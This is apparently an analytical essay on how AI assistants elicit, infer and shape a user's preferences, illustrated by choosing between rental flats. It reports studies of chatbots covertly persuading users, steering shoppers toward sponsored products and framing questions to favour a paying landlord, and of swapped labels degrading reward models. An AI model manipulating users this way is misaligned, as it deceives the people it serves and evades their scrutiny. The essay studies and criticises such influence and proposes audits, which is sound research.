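If a mark never drives anyone away from the marked option, these figures divide the patients into three groups. In the 2013 trial, 43% would choose comfort care on any form, 23% would not choose it on any form, and 34% would choose whichever option was marked. In the larger trial, the last group is 26%. However, many patients never returned a form, and counting them as not choosing comfort care reduces the gap in the larger trial from 26 percentage points to 12.

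People with firm preferences override defaults. Halpern and colleagues mention the American Medicare drug plan, which had a standard deductible of $250 a year, but most people picked plans with no deductible. The size of a default effect is therefore a rough measure of how many people have no settled view. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a large effect among Chinese cancer patients, 32.6% of whom chose comfort care when it was already marked on the form, compared with 16.3% on the matching form with nothing marked.

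In the larger American trial, the forms changed what patients chose but not how many days they spent out of hospital, or any other clinical outcome. A default in a flat search would have a more direct effect. If the assistant says "I'll apply for flat B tonight unless you object", that works like a box already marked on a form, and the person may end up with a lease.

### Answers people did not give

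An assistant can also influence a preference by reporting it back wrongly. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people doing the kind of work developers use to train chatbots. They picked the better AI reply in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

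Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. Their explanations varied more than one would expect from so few objections.

| What the explanation referred to | Cases |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The reply they had picked | 69 |
| The reply they had rejected | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 |

The page displayed only one reply, so some people may have sensed that something was wrong without being sure enough to object. They also had little reason to care about the replies. A user who chose flat B would surely notice an application for flat A, but might not notice if the assistant said "so the commute is your priority" after a hesitant answer about both. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapped choices carried over into later choices, and even changed how people intended to vote, so a mistaken summary could become accurate once the user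 accepts it.

Wu also tested how swapped answers would affect a reward model, which learns from such comparisons to score replies and so guides a chatbot's training, by randomly swapping a share of the labels in an existing dataset. In a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were swapped. In a larger model, it halved at 33%. The usual measure of accuracy showed little of this effect, falling by only 2.5 percentage points when 20% of the labels were swapped. Swaps did the most damage in close comparisons, where people are least sure of their answers.

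People didn't notice 91% of the swaps in the experiment, which shows that they rarely catch an error once someone else has made it. The figure doesn't estimate how many real training labels are wrong, because ordinary software records the reply a person picked, and in the experiment that first choice was sound.

### The wording of the question

Some researchers have changed people's answers on purpose. An algorithm that learns from human comparisons has to assume some rule by which people turn what they want into answers. If people follow a different rule, the algorithm learns the wrong goals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the assumed rule.

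Participants learnt a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving. One rule judges a stretch by the points collected along the way, and the other by how far the moves fell short of the best possible play. The two rules can disagree about which of two stretches is better when the vehicle in one of them picks up coins while heading away from its destination.

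The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a rule. Displaying the relevant score beside each path worked, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked, in groups of 10, although one of the two rules did not carry over to a new game. Rewording the standard question, "Which path do you prefer?", had smaller effects. In groups of nine, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards the first rule, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards a rule the researchers had not been aiming for.

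Groups this small can't reliably show how large a wording effect is, and neither can the 15-person survey in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that rewording two requests changed the requests' average ratings by 17.7 points out of 100. The unintended shift is still a useful warning that even careful designers can fail to predict the effect of a small change in wording.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in their game, because they had told participants how many points everything was worth. The flat-hunter has no such scores. "Which flat would make next month easier?" and "Which flat is the more sensible decision?" might lead them to form different weights, rather than express one they already had. Similarly, teaching someone to think in swings from worst to best, as a decision analyst does, makes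 their answers fit the additive model but may also change what they want.

### Open and covert argument

A chatbot can go further and argue for an answer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares doing this openly and covertly. In the study, 3,160 American voters first spent four weeks having ordinary conversations with a general-purpose chatbot built for the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

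On one survey question, treated as a vote, the open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though they did have a slight effect on a broader index of three questions.

Covert argument failed partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the subject. Even among those it reached, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also have mattered, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards.

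A side experiment in the same study is more relevant to the flat-hunter. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant rarely gets a chance to discuss basic income, but it can discuss flats throughout the flat-hunter's conversation.

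Political opinions are an imperfect guide to personal tradeoffs for other reasons too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly by supplying more information faster. There are many facts to cite about a public policy, but few that bear on how much a particular person minds half an hour on a train. People also live with the flat they choose, so they have more reason to resist bad advice and will find out if it was bad. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues were arguing against views that people had already expressed, whereas a user who has never considered what a minute is worth has no such view to defend.

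Two studies looked at more everyday choices. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping chatbots with 2,012 people and found that the chatbots could steer them towards sponsored products, largely without their noticing. Users may therefore accept a slanted question from an assistant that they would challenge from a letting agent.

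### Testing the safeguards

One proposed remedy is to give the user two opposed framings. Suppose the user travels to work 20 days a month. The assistant could truthfully say that flat A saves 240 hours a year for €13 a day, or that it costs €4,800 a year more and shortens each journey by half an hour. If the user picks the same flat after hearing each description, the choice didn't depend on the framing. If the user switches, the assistant knows the preference is unsettled, but still doesn't know which flat to rent. The second answer also isn't independent of the first, because the user has already heard the first description and may want to seem consistent.

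Suggesting no figure is simpler than suggesting figures from both ends of the range (counter-anchors), and it worked about as well in the anchoring experiment on rents.

Varying the order of options is more useful to researchers than to a single user. If an assistant lists flat A first for half its users, the advantage of being first cancels out overall, but each user still sees only one order, which may influence their choice. Random order does ensure that no landlord systematically benefits. An assistant could also show one user both orders, but it would have to ask twice.

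Asking people for their reasons is a weaker test than it sounds, because people in Wu's experiment gave specific reasons for choices they had not made. Reasons can still help someone else find a mistake. Of the 200 swaps, people objected to 18 and gave explanations that fitted their original choice in another 69, so a careful reader could have caught 87. If a user picks flat B and explains that they want to be home for dinner, an assistant should check whether it has misunderstood.

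It is less clear that thinking about reasons changes what people choose. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial in which seriously ill hospital patients either deliberated about treatments or had to answer intuitively. The two groups' preferences did not differ. Their preferences may already have been firm, although the trials of marked forms suggest that many patients' preferences about such care are not. Slovic recommends sifting reasons for another purpose, to give patients a rationale that may protect them from regret. A rationale can do that whichever option it supports.

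Disclosure has a poor record of removing influence. After patients had returned their forms, Halpern and colleagues telephoned them, explained the marked options, read back their choices and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a choice about care. These patients had already signed, so an earlier warning might have done more. But *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which the messages were labeled from the start. Most participants believed the labels, and the messages were just as persuasive. "Sponsored" labels also did little in the shopping study, perhaps because people could see that a product was sponsored but not how the chatbot was arguing for it. Velez's participants could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still influenced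 them.

Disclosure still lets people object or go elsewhere, which they can't do if they don't know about the influence. An assistant should therefore disclose how it chose a default, but it can't treat the user's silence afterwards as proof that the default made no difference.

Requiring an assistant to be accurate works better against falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. An assistant under that rule couldn't invent a rail closure to put the user off flat B. It could still choose whether to give the travel time as 240 hours a year or half an hour a journey, since both are true.

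Kanwal and Tran propose to govern influence on preferences over time instead of regulating each question separately. They treat alignment as a control problem in which a system's actions change both the world and what people want. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent and well informed, to be ones the person endorses on reflection, and to stay within limits that exclude manipulation. The changes should also leave the person more capable of acting under uncertainty. This approach could catch effects that no single conversation reveals. For example, years of seeing listings sorted by rent could lead someone to think of themselves as frugal.

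The condition of reflective endorsement is hard to apply, because the influence may also produce the endorsement. Two months after the telephone calls in the 2013 trial, patients' satisfaction with their planning averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 whichever form they had received. Asking those patients whether they were happy with their choices could not have revealed that the forms had affected them. Having the assistant control how a user's preferences develop is also risky, because somebody has to decide which developments are acceptable. A limit imposed from outside on what the assistant may do would involve less power over the user than a target for what the user should come to want.

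### Is any question neutral?

Saying as little as possible has effects of its own, even when the aim is to avoid influencing people. *Factors associated with the designation of a health care proxy* describes a French hospital whose advance directive contains very few instructions, so as not to influence patients. But in the 2013 trial, even the American form with no marks listed comfort care first, and people tend to pick what comes first. A patient who left the form blank would also leave the decision to relatives and clinicians, in a health system that usually tries to prolong life.

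The flat-hunter's question has no neutral version either. The assistant could say that each month flat A costs €400 more and saves 20 hours. That avoids setting a yearly total against a daily one, but it works out at €20 an hour, which may lead the user to think about wages. Leaving out the numbers brings back the problem of users imagining the wrong rents and journeys. Kanwal and Tran are right that a system which structures a choice always favours some responses over others, but an assistant can still ask a better question by avoiding mismatched units, irrelevant figures and a pre-selected flat.

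If influence is unavoidable, its presence can't separate manipulation from help. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses this by deceiving them. Suppose the assistant believes that people underestimate how much they will dislike a long commute. It could say so and present the evidence, and the user could disagree. Or it could keep that belief to itself and give the commute in hours per year and the rent in euros per day. The second approach doesn't deceive the user about any single fact, but it gives them no reason to consider, so a definition of manipulation that requires false statements would not cover it.

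A better test is why the assistant chose the wording. It is helping if it chose the wording to make the options easier to understand, would use the same wording if that favoured the other flat, and would explain the choice if asked. It is manipulating the user if it chose the wording to get a particular answer and relies on the user not noticing. This test also makes MacLean's demand that physicians take part without dominating somewhat more specific, because the patient or user can question the framing and ask for another.

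The user usually can't apply this test alone. An assistant that earns a commission on flat A and one that earns nothing might both ask whether rent or commuting matters more, in the same words and with the same effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's responses to the same prompts over time. An auditor could repeat the same request about the flats many times, changing only which landlord pays the commission. If the question, the units or the order of the flats changes to favour whichever landlord pays, the assistant is steering its users.

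## When can an assistant infer the tradeoff?

An assistant that asks nothing can't sway the user with its wording. It could estimate how much weight the user gives to rent from what it already knows, and rent a flat on that basis. It might know which flats the user has rented before, how they rated earlier listings, what they once wrote about a job with a long commute, and what people with similar records chose.

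Evidence from a user's past behaviour has some of the same problems as a direct answer, because it also depends on the situation that produced it. A past rental is a choice between flats, a star rating is a judgement of one flat at a time, and a remark about commuting was probably a reply to something. The assistant also has to work out how much of this behaviour reflects what the user wanted and how much came from haste, habit or bad information.

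### Separating preferences from mistakes

Suppose the user's last three flats were all cheap and far from work. They may care more about money than time, or they may care more about time but keep underestimating how much they will dislike the commute. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

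They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, then

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still can't determine the reward function from it, because the planner that turns the reward into π is also unknown. Any reward function fits π, since the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces π.

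Favoring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Low rent, somewhat more than a short commute | Fairly well, with some biases |
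| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes cheap, distant flats regardless |
| Perfect | To take exactly the flats they took | Without ever making a mistake |
| Reversed | To avoid exactly the flats they took | Always picks what they least want |

The absurd explanations are short because each one needs only a program that copies the behaviour, plus a few lines. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour with a program of similar length. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

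In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet, although his confident play suggests that his hand is even stronger. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be relying on her reading of his behaviour. We could watch how she plays when she knows his cards, but we would learn something from that only if we assumed that she then acts sensibly.

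The same difficulty arose with the flat-hunter's conflicting answers, which could reflect either one true weight plus a bias or a different weight for each question. Armstrong and Mindermann assume there is a reward function to find, but there may not be one if the user has no settled tradeoff.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is harder still when the assistant has influenced that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting sales that people like the products. In their model, a system that assigns even a small probability to a preference it created being genuine may do better in expectation by creating one that is easy to satisfy. An assistant should therefore be wary of treating choices from its own lists as independent evidence of what the user wants.

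### What added assumptions buy

To infer a tradeoff, an assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these beliefs from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is acting foolishly.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For two flats, the probability of choosing A is

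1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(A) − v(B)))),

where v is the value of each flat to the user and β is how reliably they choose the better one. Someone who chooses A 73% of the time has a difference in value of about 1/β, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time has a difference of about 3/β. Under this assumption, the user's mistakes reveal how strongly they prefer A.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can infer about someone still discovering what they like depends on what the observer assumes about how that person learns and chooses. The person might be a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If the viewer is noisily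 rational and their estimates become accurate over time, the observer can recover the strength of the preference from how often they choose each option, provided the observer knows the noise parameter β and fixes the sum of the options' values.

For the flat-hunter, the assumption fails systematically. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, many students chose the safer bet all eight times but put a higher value on the long shot. Fitting a model of noisy rationality to their choices would indicate a strong preference for the safer bet, while fitting it to their valuations would indicate the opposite preference.

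*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that a wrong model of people's behaviour almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. In some settings, a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who do not discount the future at a constant rate, such as those who give extra weight to today. It finds that their behaviour does not reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them. A tenant who chose a distant flat to avoid a large deposit this month might be one of them.

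Another approach is to use outside knowledge to fix one of the unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so researchers could infer how the players believed different serves affected their chances. Researchers can also assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want. That would be reasonable for a tenant renewing the lease on flat B, but not for someone who has never taken the train from there.

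Schwarzer and colleagues train a system to predict goals from behaviour without modelling the behaviour itself, using examples whose goals are already known. With enough data, its predictions become as good as the evidence allows, provided that later behaviour is of the same kind as in the training examples. The researchers knew the goals in their robotics experiments, but for flats, somebody would have to give each past tenant a correct weight for rent. They could use the sum the tenant once stated or the tenant's satisfaction after a year, but either would mean deciding which of the tenant's answers counts.

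### Ratings and stated priorities

A user's own ratings avoid some of these problems, but only if the user rates similar things similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this using ratings on 100-point scales of chatbots' replies (PRISM) and of how harmful various requests were (PluriHarms). They looked for similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart, and found this in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

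Those percentages are a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves. A language model matched similar pairs by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and some of the matched pairs differed in ways that mattered. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies as well as identical prompts, so in the rest people may simply have preferred one reply to the other. Of those 65, 44 also involved the same chatbot, and the researchers sorted these by hand. Widening the pool of PRISM pairs raised the rate to about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

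In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from pairs of requests that the researchers thought people should rate differently. In one such pair, both requests were about gaining a child's trust online, but one concerned younger children. The other 281 observations came from pairs the researchers considered equivalent, and in 29.2% of those the two ratings differed by more than 15 points. These differences are better evidence of inconsistency, although they come from only three pairs of requests.

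Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. In their simulations, which drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones changed 11. The 17 changes are about 11% of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, so the published figure seems to combine the two counts. Their filter also measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings, rather than whether the person gave the same item the same rating twice. Someone who drew careful distinctions between mild and serious breaches of privacy could therefore look inconsistent.

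One objection is that developers could handle all this with a better model of noise, such as one that estimates each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They add that the less consistent raters judged requests less harmful on average, so their inconsistency was not symmetrical noise. This argument is weaker than the first because of how they measured consistency. A richer model could include an effect of wording, but it would still need a further assumption to establish which wording gave the right answer.

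Stored statements about priorities also may not reveal how a user would trade one attribute against another. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies requests such as "cheap and clean hotel", which show what the user cares about most. In its model, the probability of naming one attribute before another depends only on the difference between their weights, which here need not add up to 1. Suppose one user gives rent a weight of 0.3 and the commute 0.1, while another gives them 2.3 and 2.1. Both would name rent first 55% of the time. But the first user prefers flat B, because rent counts three times as much as the commute, and the second prefers flat A, because the two count almost equally.

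Cao and colleagues prove that an assistant relying only on such rankings can keep making the same serious mistake indefinitely. It also needs feedback on outcomes, such as how satisfied users were with their hotels. The proof depends on their model of how people state priorities, but the practical point is more general. An assistant can't infer from "prefers low rent" whether €400 a month is too much for half an hour.

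### Predicting one person

Some researchers combine many kinds of evidence in a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about a person and answers questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated 1,052 people from interviews. Wang, Hunt and colleagues report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) that these simulations matched people's survey answers 86% as often as the people matched their own answers when asked again. In another project, Twin-2K-500, more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions. Their digital twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the accuracy the people themselves achieved when retested.

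A twin's predictions can be highly accurate yet contain little information about the individual. If 70% of people would take the near flat, an assistant that predicts the near flat for everyone will be right 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using the Twin-2K-500 data to test whether twins could identify who differed from the average. The twins could reproduce average effects, but their predictions gave little information about which people departed from them. Shuffling such predictions among the participants would not change the average.

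Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins built with several models on the same data had accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. But most correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers to individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.20 and only a modest gain in accuracy over the same language model without the personal information.

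An assistant would probably learn more from how the user has dealt with earlier commutes than from their age and income. When Zhang and Ma had twins predict answers to a personality test, the twins did almost as well with a selection of the person's closely related answers as with everything known about the person, but worse with demographic details alone.

The twins also lacked some human biases. Those built with DeepSeek models did not show the framing effect found in the human participants. In a task where people guess which of two outcomes will come next, all the models always picked the likelier outcome, which only 30% of people did. These biases are missing because of the language model, and there is no evidence that the user would choose as the twin does if they thought more carefully, so the twin can't be assumed to represent the user without their biases.

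Even a perfect twin would not settle the flat-hunter's tradeoff. Retest consistency measures whether people give the same answer to the same question again. A flat-hunter who always says that the commute matters more, but always names a sum too small to justify flat A, is consistent on retest. A perfect twin would reproduce both answers, and the assistant would still have to choose between them.

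### Choosing with several possible weights

An assistant can consider which flat to choose under several possible weights for rent instead of looking for more evidence. In the earlier example, direct rating gave rent a weight of 0.40, swing weighting gave 0.588 and matching gave 0.60. Their average is exactly 9/17, or about 0.529, the weight at which flats A and B tie.

The tie also shows how arbitrary averaging can be. Adding the weight of 0.25 from the Analytic Hierarchy Process lowers the average to 0.46, which favours flat A. Dropping the direct rating raises it to 0.594, which favours flat B. The assistant could instead average the implied prices of half an hour, which are €675, €315 and €300. Their mean of €430 exceeds the €400 difference in rent and so favours A, but their median of €315 favours B.

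The assistant can use minimax regret to choose a flat without taking an average or assigning probabilities. The regret of renting a flat at a given weight is the value of the best flat at that weight minus the value of the one rented. The assistant finds each flat's largest regret over all the weights it considers possible, then picks the flat whose largest regret is smallest. Between weights of 0.40 and 0.60, flat A's largest regret is 0.10, at a weight of 0.60, and flat B's is 0.183, at 0.40, so the assistant picks A.

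This comparison is less objective than it looks because it sets a loss at one weight against a loss at another. Each weight defines a separate value function on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tenth of a point need not mean the same amount of satisfaction on both. Measuring the losses in euros or minutes would not solve this, because the rate of exchange between euros and minutes is itself in dispute.

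| Unit of regret | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Flat chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the value scale | 0.128 | 0.183 | A |
| Euros a month | 124 | 275 | A |
| Minutes on each journey | 13.5 | 12.2 | B |

Measuring regret in minutes changes the choice because each euro is worth more minutes when rent has a high weight. The rule also depends heavily on the ends of the range, which may come from the user's least careful answers.

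A better flat can make any such rule unnecessary. Suppose the landlord of flat C cuts the rent from €1,200 to €1,150, and a new direct bus shortens the commute from 36 minutes to 30.

| Weight of rent | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.792 | 0.396 | 0.708 |
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.683 |
| 0.588 | 0.510 | 0.593 | 0.652 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.650 |

Flat C now beats both of the others at every weight between 0.375 and 0.667, and ties with one of them at each end point. This range covers anyone for whom half an hour is worth between €225 and €750 a month. The assistant compares the flats at one weight at a time, so it never has to compare losses across weights. If it is confident that the weight lies in this range, it gains nothing by asking about the weight.

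Flat C didn't have this advantage before the changes. The midpoint between A and B is a rent of €1,200 and a commute of 35 minutes, and the old flat C was a minute worse than that. The new flat C beats the midpoint on both rent and commute. With linear values, any flat that does so will be the best of the three around the weight at which A and B tie. An assistant that can't choose between two flats may therefore do better to search for a third like this than to keep studying the user.

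The assistant should still check the answers that gave the most extreme weights. Flat A is best at a weight of 0.25, so the assistant needs a reason to reject the answer that gave that weight, such as the implausibly high price it implies for half an hour. The calculation also assumes linear values. If a 20-minute commute would let the user collect a child from school and a 30-minute one would not, flat C could be a bad compromise.

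### Methods that keep a set of weights

Decision analysts have methods for recommending an option without settling on a single weight. In robust ordinal regression, the analyst starts with comparisons the person is sure about and keeps every value function that is consistent with them. An option is "necessarily" at least as good as another if it scores at least as high under all of those functions, and "possibly" at least as good if it does so under at least one.

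Suppose the user has knowingly paid €100 a month more to live 10 minutes nearer to work, but refused to pay €225 more for the same gain. If values are linear, those decisions are consistent only with weights from 0.40 to 0.60. Flat C is better than A and B at every weight in that range, so it is necessarily better, while A and B are each possibly better than the other because their order depends on the weight. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's relation, but it compares options across value functions instead of choice situations.

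Each comparison rules out some weights, so conflicting comparisons can rule out all of them. If the user also refused to pay €80 to live 10 minutes nearer, the weight would have to be both at most 0.60 and at least 0.652. The analyst can allow for some error or ask the user to withdraw a comparison. An assistant that suspects the user formed both preferences while answering could instead keep a range that includes the weights each answer supports. This allows fewer firm conclusions, but it avoids treating one answer as a mistake without evidence.

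People can also express what they want as limits. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes soft bounds, which are targets, from hard bounds, which an option must not break. One example is brachytherapy, in which clinicians place a source of radiation close to a tumour. A clinician might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour but insist on at least 90%. They might also aim to keep the bladder's dose below 513 centigrays but refuse to exceed 601.

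The system keeps a probability distribution over the weights and the bounds, and shows a few options chosen to do well across the remaining possibilities. The user then moves one bound. The system treats the new number as an imprecise reading of the user's ideal bound and gives more probability to weights that favour options near it. It also checks separately for good options outside the stated bounds. If the flat-hunter set a limit of €1,200, for example, this check could bring up flat A.

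Chen and colleagues tested the system on three real cervical cancer cases and in a study where people chose AI-generated pictures for magazine covers. They report that it made decisions more efficient and people more confident in them. But the model treats each user's ideal bounds as fixed from the start. If someone raises their rent limit from €1,000 to €1,200 after seeing what is available, the system combines both figures as noisy readings of a single limit. The earlier figure still affects the estimate, even if seeing the options led the user to abandon it.

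### When nobody can ask

Sometimes the person can't answer. Bioethicists have proposed patient preference predictors, computer models that estimate which treatment a patient would have chosen if they could still decide. A simple predictor could use the choices of people of a similar age with a similar illness, and a more personal one could also use the patient's own messages and medical decisions. Supporters hope that these predictors would be more accurate than a relative's guess and ease the family's burden of deciding. Critics object that a statistical pattern is not the patient's own reason for choosing a treatment.

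Inferring the tradeoff is also harder when people form preferences as they choose, because the training data then depend on how the question was asked. In Halpern and colleagues' 2013 trial of advance directives, most patients who returned a form chose comfort care when that option was already marked, but most did not when extending life was already marked. A predictor based only on the majority's choice would therefore make opposite predictions depending on which form its developers had used.

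A predictor can be right or wrong about patients who would make the same choice on any form. For patients who would accept whichever option was already marked, it could at best predict their choice on a particular form. Its developers should therefore test it against answers to several versions of the question and report when its prediction changes with the version.

A doctor may still have to use such a prediction, because an unconscious patient can't reply and making no decision also results in some form of treatment. The relevant comparison is with a family member's guess or the hospital's default. The flat-hunter can answer a message, so an assistant needs a better reason to rely on an equally good prediction.

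## When should an assistant leave the choice open?

If an assistant can neither get a steady answer from the user nor predict one, it does not have to settle the tradeoff immediately. It can postpone the choice, for example by telling the user that both flats are available until Friday and that it will ask again on Thursday. It can take a reversible step, such as paying a refundable deposit that holds one flat without committing the user. Or it can hand the decision back to the user, along with the rents and journey times.

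*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) discusses deferral to other people, to one's future self and to "nature", which means letting the status quo stand. An assistant that hands the choice back defers to another person, and one that postpones defers to the user's future self. If nobody has acted by Friday, either can become deferral to nature, and the user stays where they are. With a refundable deposit on flat A, the user instead gets that flat unless someone cancels in time.

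### Why a person might pay to wait

Economists usually assume that a set of options is worth only as much as its best option, so someone who prefers flat A would gain nothing from also being able to take flat B. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people for whom a set is always at least as good as any part of it, and having both flats available can be better than having either one alone.

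The usual interpretation is that these people are unsure what they will want later. The value of a set M is then

V(M) = Σ p(s) max u(x, s),

where s is a taste the person may turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options x in M.

Suppose the user can sign a lease now or keep both flats open for a week, after which they will know whether half an hour of travel is worth €675 or €300 a month to them. These values correspond to weights of 0.40 and 0.60, and for now they are equally likely. Flat A costs €400 a month more than flat B. The table shows how much better off the user would be, in euros a month, than if they had signed for B.

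| This week | Half an hour is worth €675 | Half an hour is worth €300 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for A | 275 | −100 | 87.50 |
| Sign for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep both open | 275 | 0 | 137.50 |

Keeping both flats open is worth €50 a month more than signing for A, which comes to €600 over a one-year lease. This assumes that a euro matters equally to the user whichever taste they turn out to have.

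The example also gives the user definite odds for each taste, but someone who can't rank the flats may have none. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines a rule that needs no odds: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under the usual assumptions about choosing between sets, a person who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must always prefer flexibility, so they would never want a shorter list. But someone torn between A and B might ask the assistant to hide an expensive flat they know would tempt them.

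When waiting has a downside, it makes sense only if the person might later be able to rank options they can't rank now. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) note in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that the economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness in preferences "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Waiting a week might resolve tentative incompleteness but may do nothing for the assertive kind.

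In *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, Kraus and Sagi (1999) derive a theory in which the range of tastes a person might end up with can narrow or stay the same over time but never widen. This can fail if people construct their preferences when they choose, because next week's question may produce a weight that none of this week's answers implied.

### What waiting costs

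Someone else may rent flat A during the week. If the chance of that is q, and flats like B are easy to find, keeping the choice open is worth 137.50 × (1 − q) euros a month. This exceeds the €87.50 from signing for A only if q is below 36%.

If a temporary room also costs the user €150 a week more than either flat would, the limit falls to 27%. If there is an even chance that the user will learn during the week what half an hour is worth to them, it falls to 11%. If they will learn nothing, waiting is a loss at any value of q. An assistant that justifies a delay by the value of flexibility therefore needs to estimate how fast flats are taken and what the user will learn in the meantime.

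Waiting also favours the default. If the user's lease renews automatically before they choose between A and B, they stay in their current home without having compared it with either. Some theories of incomplete preference, such as Truman Bewley's, describe people as keeping the status quo when they have no definite preference for something else. The assistant can at least include the current home as an option, with its rent and journey time, and say when the lease renews.

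### Why people put choices off

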